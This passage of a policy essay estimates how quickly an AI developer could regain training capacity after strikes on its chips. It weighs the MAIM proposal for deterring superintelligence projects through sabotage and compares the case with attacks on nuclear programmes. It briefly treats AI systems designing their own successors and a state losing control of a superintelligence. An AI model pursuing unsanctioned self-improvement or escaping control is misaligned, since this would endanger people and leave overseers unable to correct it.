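The developer could get more out of its surviving chips by improving its methods. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, has contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Some of his evidence comes from models that improved although the first and largest stage of their training had hardly changed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, so the gains came from later training.

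A developer with surviving weights could likewise try to improve its old model instead of training one from scratch. The later training also needs compute, so the gains in Kaplan's examples did not come from ideas alone.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the contribution of better methods separately. They combined results from 38 tests of 179 models into a single capability scale and then fitted a simple equation:

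capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing larger and smaller models from the same family, which share the same methods and data, gives an estimate of k. It averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about six times less training compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

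Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if compute stayed constant. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A developer that could never buy another chip would therefore still improve its models at a little over half the usual pace, if it kept finding or copying better methods at the usual rate.

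The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mainly because the three Llama families yielded different values of k. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold.

### How long the setback lasts

A developer's effective training capacity is its number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a strike leaves one-eighth of the chips, and methods improve sixfold a year, the capacity is back at its old level after t years, where:

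1/8 × 6^t = 1, so t = ln 8 / ln 6 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months

The developer needs no new chips for this. If it also doubles its surviving stock of chips every year, capacity grows twelvefold a year, and an eightfold increase takes ln 8 / ln 12 years, or about 10 months.

The developer would still have a good model during those months, because it keeps its old weights, but it could not train a new model of that quality from scratch. The strike therefore slows its future progress more than it reduces its present capability. Losing an enrichment plant is different, because the state can make no more material until it has a new one.

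Future progress is also the right measure of the setback. If capacity grows twelvefold a year both with and without the strike, the developer reaches every later level 10 months late. If the strike also cuts off its supply of new chips, the delay keeps growing. The developer would then need about 31 months to reach a capacity it would otherwise have reached in 12, a setback of 19 months.

A rival that was equal before the strike now has eight times the capacity, and it keeps that advantage as long as both improve at the same rate. The struck developer can regain its old capacity within 14 months and still be behind. This matters for proposals to hold back rivals by sabotage, because there the attacker cares about the lead.

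The following table shows that the recovery time depends heavily on the assumed rates. The last column uses the rate at which the world's stock of AI compute has grown since 2022, about 3.3-fold a year (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*).

| Yearly gain from better methods | No new chips | Chips double yearly | Chips grow 3.3-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate) | Never | 36 months | 21 months |
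| 2.4-fold (half the usual pace of research) | 28 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 23 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 14 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 50-fold (highest estimate) | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months |

New chips speed up the recovery less than one might expect, unless methods hardly improve. If methods improve sixfold a year, even 3.3-fold growth in chips shortens the recovery by only about six months.

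### Would research continue at the same pace?

The sixfold rate comes from a period when the leading developers' compute grew every year. They use much of that compute to test new methods, most of which fail. Kaplan, who stresses the importance of algorithmic progress, also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A laboratory with one-eighth of its chips would run fewer experiments and find fewer improvements. If its research went half as fast, a sixfold gain would take two years instead of one, and recovery without new chips would take 28 months instead of 14.

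AI now does a growing share of AI research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects this to speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much, according to IT Home's *Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute* (2026). Relying on AI would also make research more vulnerable to a strike. A physicist can keep thinking about a problem after the laboratory is destroyed, but an AI model cannot continue its research without chips to run on, even if its weights are safe. The more a developer relies on AI for research, the more a strike on its chips resembles the killing of scientists, except that the developer can run the same weights on new chips.

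Some improvements may also be worth less to a developer with fewer chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a small training run but by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out such effects. The problem is probably minor for a developer that has lost seven-eighths of its chips, because its largest training run shrinks only eightfold. It would be much more serious for a developer left with a few hundred chips.

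On the other hand, a developer does not have to discover everything itself. Researchers publish some methods, take others with them to new jobs, and learn from the models that competitors release. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that methods spread within months, even to places with less hardware. China has only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres, but a Chinese company makes the best open-weight model. Some of that success may depend on learning from American models, so an attack on American developers might slow Chinese progress too. But if only one developer were attacked, it could keep up with much of the field by copying its rivals.

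### Could it replace the chips?

New chips are plentiful by historical standards. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed processors equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The invented developer that lost 875,000 H100-equivalents could replace them with less than half of that quarter's shipments.

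The replacement chips would also be better than the ones the developer lost, at least for running models. Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold. The developer could therefore serve the same customers with fewer H100-equivalents than it had before.

The 10-month figure may be too high, because it assumes that the developer's purchases double only the one-eighth of its stock that survived. A company that had been doubling its whole stock each year would already have much larger orders in place. If those orders still arrived at a steady rate, and methods still improved sixfold a year, the company would regain its old capacity in about five months.

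To recover, the developer would need replacement chips and somewhere to install them. Other buyers are waiting for the same chips, so a manufacturer would have to move the developer ahead of them, and a government at war might seize the supply for its own use. A hostile country that controlled chip exports could refuse to sell at all, much as Iraq's centrifuge engineers were cut off from foreign suppliers after 1990.

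New chips also need a hall with power and cooling. As with the bombed enrichment plant, the developer can resume work only when the slower task is finished, whether that is replacing the equipment or rebuilding the site. If it gets its chips within five months but needs two years to rebuild the hall and its power supply, it can't use the chips until then unless it finds room in someone else's building. Amazon had more money and more experience of building data centres than almost anyone, but its damaged sites in the Gulf were still not back in service after six months.

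## Whether attacks on AI hardware could hold back a rival

A developer that lost most of its chips might regain its training capacity within a year or two. Some strategists think the threat of such a delay could keep the peace. In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states should deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

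### What a strike would have to achieve

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the only state with such a system could develop new weapons far faster than its rivals and might even defeat their nuclear forces. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Either way, the rivals would have a reason to stop the project early.

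Hendrycks and his colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. This could quickly widen a small lead. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to step in.

An attacker could begin by covertly spoiling a training run, and attack buildings only if that failed. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks the possible steps by severity, from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, through killings of leading researchers and missile strikes on data centres, to nuclear attacks. Starting with the milder steps shows the other side where the limit lies and leaves time to negotiate.

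Under MAIM, a state attacks first, while its rival is still building, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope to hold off dangerous projects "for some years", until states have limits on AI that they can verify, which doesn't require destroying the rival's know-how. Delaney counts a delay of six months as success.

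On the central estimate, a developer that lost seven-eighths of its chips would regain its old training capacity in about 14 months, even without new chips. One very large strike could therefore meet Delaney's standard but probably not Hendrycks and Khoja's. To hold the developer back for several years, an attacker would have to keep striking or cut off the supply of chips.

### The objection from surviving know-how

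Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that better methods and chips don't depend on big data centres in particular places. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. Eventually a state could surpass today's best models without any large data centre for an enemy to bomb, especially if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

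The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model could fall quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that it takes a million H100-equivalents today. If methods improve sixfold a year, the same job would take about 28,000 in two years and fewer than 5,000 in three. Even on the older estimate of threefold a year, about 37,000 would be enough after three years. An attacker who can find every site with a million chips might miss one with 5,000. Attacks would slow the trend if they left researchers short of chips for experiments, but the target could still copy methods from abroad.

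How much surviving know-how matters depends on what the attacker fears. If it fears that a rival will pull ahead, better methods are less of a problem, because its own developers can use them too and have more chips to run them on. If it fears that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, being ahead doesn't protect it, since any developer that reaches the dangerous level could cause the disaster. MAIM is meant to prevent both, and surviving know-how is a much bigger obstacle to preventing the loss of control.

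The attacker may also be the country in the lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves, as well as to deny them to others. A short delay is worth more to a leader because it adds to its existing advantage.

The target's existing models survive as well. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggest that a dangerous capability might need only a little further training of an existing model. Rivals might then get no warning and have nothing large to strike. Barnett and Scher add that a state whose models can already do AI research on their own might advance very quickly even with limited compute. Such a state would be in much the same position as Iran,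 which needs only a small plant to enrich its 60 per cent enriched uranium to weapons grade.

Barnett and Scher also ask whether an attacker can keep sabotaging a target. The target may fix a weakness after each attack until the attacker runs out of methods. Running out may take a long time, since saboteurs damaged Iran's programme at least four times in about twelve years. But the programme grew overall, so stopping its growth would have taken more damaging or more frequent attacks.

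### Replies and further criticism

Supporters of MAIM answer that a rival can't easily put its hardware out of reach. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings so large and hot that they would be difficult to move underground. A small enrichment plant is much easier to hide. They also argue that protecting the buildings would take time and money that the developer needs for the race.

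Hendrycks and Khoja also say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for "months or years". They give no figures, but the claim is plausible because nearly every AI developer depends on a few companies with extremely specialised factories, whereas Iran can make centrifuges in its own workshops. The threat is more useful to the United States than to China, because US companies and allies control most of the AI hardware supply chain.

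Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy institute, doubted that even a credible threat would stop a determined rival. They wrote that a state would lose about as much by halting its AI programme as by having an enemy wreck it, so it might as well carry on and take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage and reply that the threats would apply to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, which a state could give up while keeping the rest of its programme.

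That reply works only if outsiders can tell which methods a developer is using. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. There may be no clear moment when AI-assisted research turns into a recursion. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal, in its current form, doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line. Hendrycks and Khoja think vague limits can still deter. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly which attacks would provoke a nuclear response.

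The number of targets is another difficulty. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Even destroying all the largest data centres would leave most of the world's AI compute intact. An attacker could cripple a single developer far more easily, but the developer's government might then order other companies to lend it their chips.

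Both countries could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria and Iran could not do when their enemies bombed them. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A nuclear arsenal doesn't deter every attack on a country's industry, as Ukraine's strikes on Russian arms factories show. But China would take a much bigger risk by bombing American data centres than Israel took by bombing Osirak.

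The danger of nuclear war also makes a rival's lead in AI less frightening. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, states have less reason to attack each other's AI projects.

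Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25 per cent. Delaney multiplies three probabilities: 70 per cent that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, 60 per cent that it then attacks and causes a delay of six months or more, and 60 per cent that the United States backs down. These are one researcher's guesses. The first two already cover the delay, so Delaney's figures imply a 42 per cent chance of a delay of at least six months, whether or not the United States then backs down.

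### Resilience as an alternative

Surviving know-how could help deter an attack, because a strike is less attractive if the target will soon recover. In another chapter of the same volume, Mueller lists spare capacity and the ability to rebuild among the ways to convince an enemy that attacking isn't worthwhile. He warns that a state pays for most such protection in advance, and that the protection may help little if some weak points remain.

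Mazarr proposes a strategy built on resilience. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse, duplicate and protect their hardware in case either broke its promise. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither side faces a single moment when it must strike or lose. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise calls for a more resilient AI industry and does not try to restrict the pace of progress.

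The MAIM proposal recommends almost the opposite, that states avoid protecting their projects in ways rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's post, suggests that states might even agree to keep their compute in a few places after they no longer need to. Each state would then have to leave its most valuable equipment exposed and trust its rivals to do the same. Developers would still have good reason to keep secret backups of their weights, which are much easier to hide than chips.

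### Restricting research as well as hardware

If know-how survives attacks on hardware, governments could try to restrict the research that produces it. Barnett and Scher ask whether controls on "algorithmic secrets", meaning unpublished methods, could lengthen the time a state needs to break an agreement. They also suggest that states might have to delete models that can automate AI research and go back to weaker ones. They think it would be hard to verify that a state had done so, and a single hidden copy would undo the deletion.

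Restrictions on research would make a chip embargo far more effective, because a developer that can get neither new chips nor better methods never regains its old capacity. But the restrictions would have to cover many countries, and inspectors would have trouble finding a small team testing ideas on a few hundred chips.

Nuclear history suggests that secrecy slows the spread of knowledge but doesn't stop it. Britain built a bomb after the United States stopped sharing nuclear information with it, and centrifuge technology spread despite export controls. AI methods have been spreading faster, judging by how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

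An agreement on research would also require consent, and scholars disagree about whether threats help to obtain it. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states would rather accept inspections than live with the constant danger of sabotage. Iraq did accept inspections after 1991, but it had lost a war and was under sanctions. Iran shut inspectors out of its bombed sites, partly because it feared another attack. The United States and China could not impose on each other the terms imposed on Iraq, so Iran's reaction is probably the better guide to how they would respond.

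Barnett and Scher would prefer an international system that could halt dangerous AI work, and eventually an agreed halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also favour cooperation, which they think is less likely than deterrence to lead to war. They concede that better methods could make violations harder to detect, although the most advanced projects may still need large, visible data centres.

### The nuclear record compared

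A lasting setback looks less likely for AI than for a nuclear programme, because developers can copy a model's weights exactly. The Soviet and British teams needed years to build a bomb even with good descriptions of one, whereas a copied model works as soon as its owner has enough chips to run it.

AI researchers are also unlikely to forget their skills during a pause, since no nuclear case shows an intact team losing much ability within two or three years. But their knowledge can go out of date. A basic centrifuge from the 1970s would still enrich uranium, whereas a leading AI model falls behind within months. A developer could therefore fall behind its rivals during a two-year pause even if its researchers forgot nothing. Nuclear history is a poor guide to this risk, because a state that wants a bomb has a fixed goal and can still reach it after a delay.

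Bombing data centres would also leave most of a rival's AI researchers alive, so most of its expertise would survive. Killing leading researchers might do more lasting harm, since AI research resembles the work of the German university departments that declined after losing their best scientists. But AI researchers often change employers and take their methods with them, so other developers would already know much of what the people killed had known.

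The difficulty of replacing equipment is the best reason to expect a lasting setback. Iraq's centrifuge engineers made no progress without foreign suppliers after 1990, and Iran needed years to add large numbers of centrifuges even though it could make its own. An AI developer under a strict chip embargo would have more trouble getting equipment than Iran did, because it couldn't make modern chips in a workshop. If it could still buy chips, it would have less trouble than Iran, because factories already make AI chips in huge numbers.

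New data centres would be easier to spot than a centrifuge hall in a mountain, which also favours the attacker, but it would be harder to tell what they were for. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. A satellite image can't show whether a building is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. American intelligence both missed a real Iraqi programme and reported one that didn't exist, and an attacker could make either mistake about AI.

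The last difference is that an AI developer can keep the capability itself after an attack, while a bombed nuclear programme usually keeps only the means to remake it. Israel destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before they had started operating. An attacker who wanted to deny a rival a particular AI model would likewise have to strike before training finished. After that, the rival could store copies of the weights anywhere, and a strike could only limit how many copies it could run and delay its next model. Limiting the number of copies could still matter a lot, because recursive self-improvement would take a huge number of AI systems working at once, all of which would need chips.

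Bombing alone has never clearly made a state lose its nuclear know-how. Where programmes did not recover for years, in Iraq after 1991 and probably in Iran since June 2025, outsiders were also restricting supplies or threatening to attack any new construction. The nuclear record therefore gives little reason to think that a single strike on AI hardware would hold back a rival, and somewhat more reason to think that a long campaign against chips and new data centres would. But Iraq and Iran were much weaker than their enemies, and nobody has tried such a campaign against the nuclear programme of a country that already had the bomb.

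### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a measurement of how much AI research slows when researchers lose most of their chips. A developer could give two similar teams the same task, allow one only an eighth as much compute, and compare how far each had improved its methods after a year. If the team with less compute kept up, surviving know-how would soon make up for lost hardware. If it fell far behind, supporters of MAIM could expect a longer delay. Chinese developers, who have had less access to the best chips, already offer a partial test, but it's hard to separate what they discovered from what they copied.

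Developers could also find out whether they can train a leading model across many small, distant sites. If they can do so at little extra cost, an attacker will have no obvious building to hit. If training still requires hundreds of thousands of chips close together, Hendrycks and Khoja are right that rivals can threaten it.

Another unknown is how much a team could achieve with existing weights and a few thousand chips. Independent testers could give a team those resources and see whether it could create a dangerous capability or automate a large part of AI research. If the team succeeded, strikes on the largest data centres would come too late.

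Barnett and Scher would also estimate how long a country would need to produce its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability from different starting points. Sagan criticised estimates of nuclear latency for tending to assume that everyone works as fast as the Americans, and the same criticism applies here. It would be better to base the estimates on how long developers actually take to replace damaged data centres, such as Amazon's in the Gulf.

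Tests like these can't show whether a nuclear-armed state would put up with repeated attacks on its data centres. Governments could learn something from war games, but the players know that no one will really fire back.
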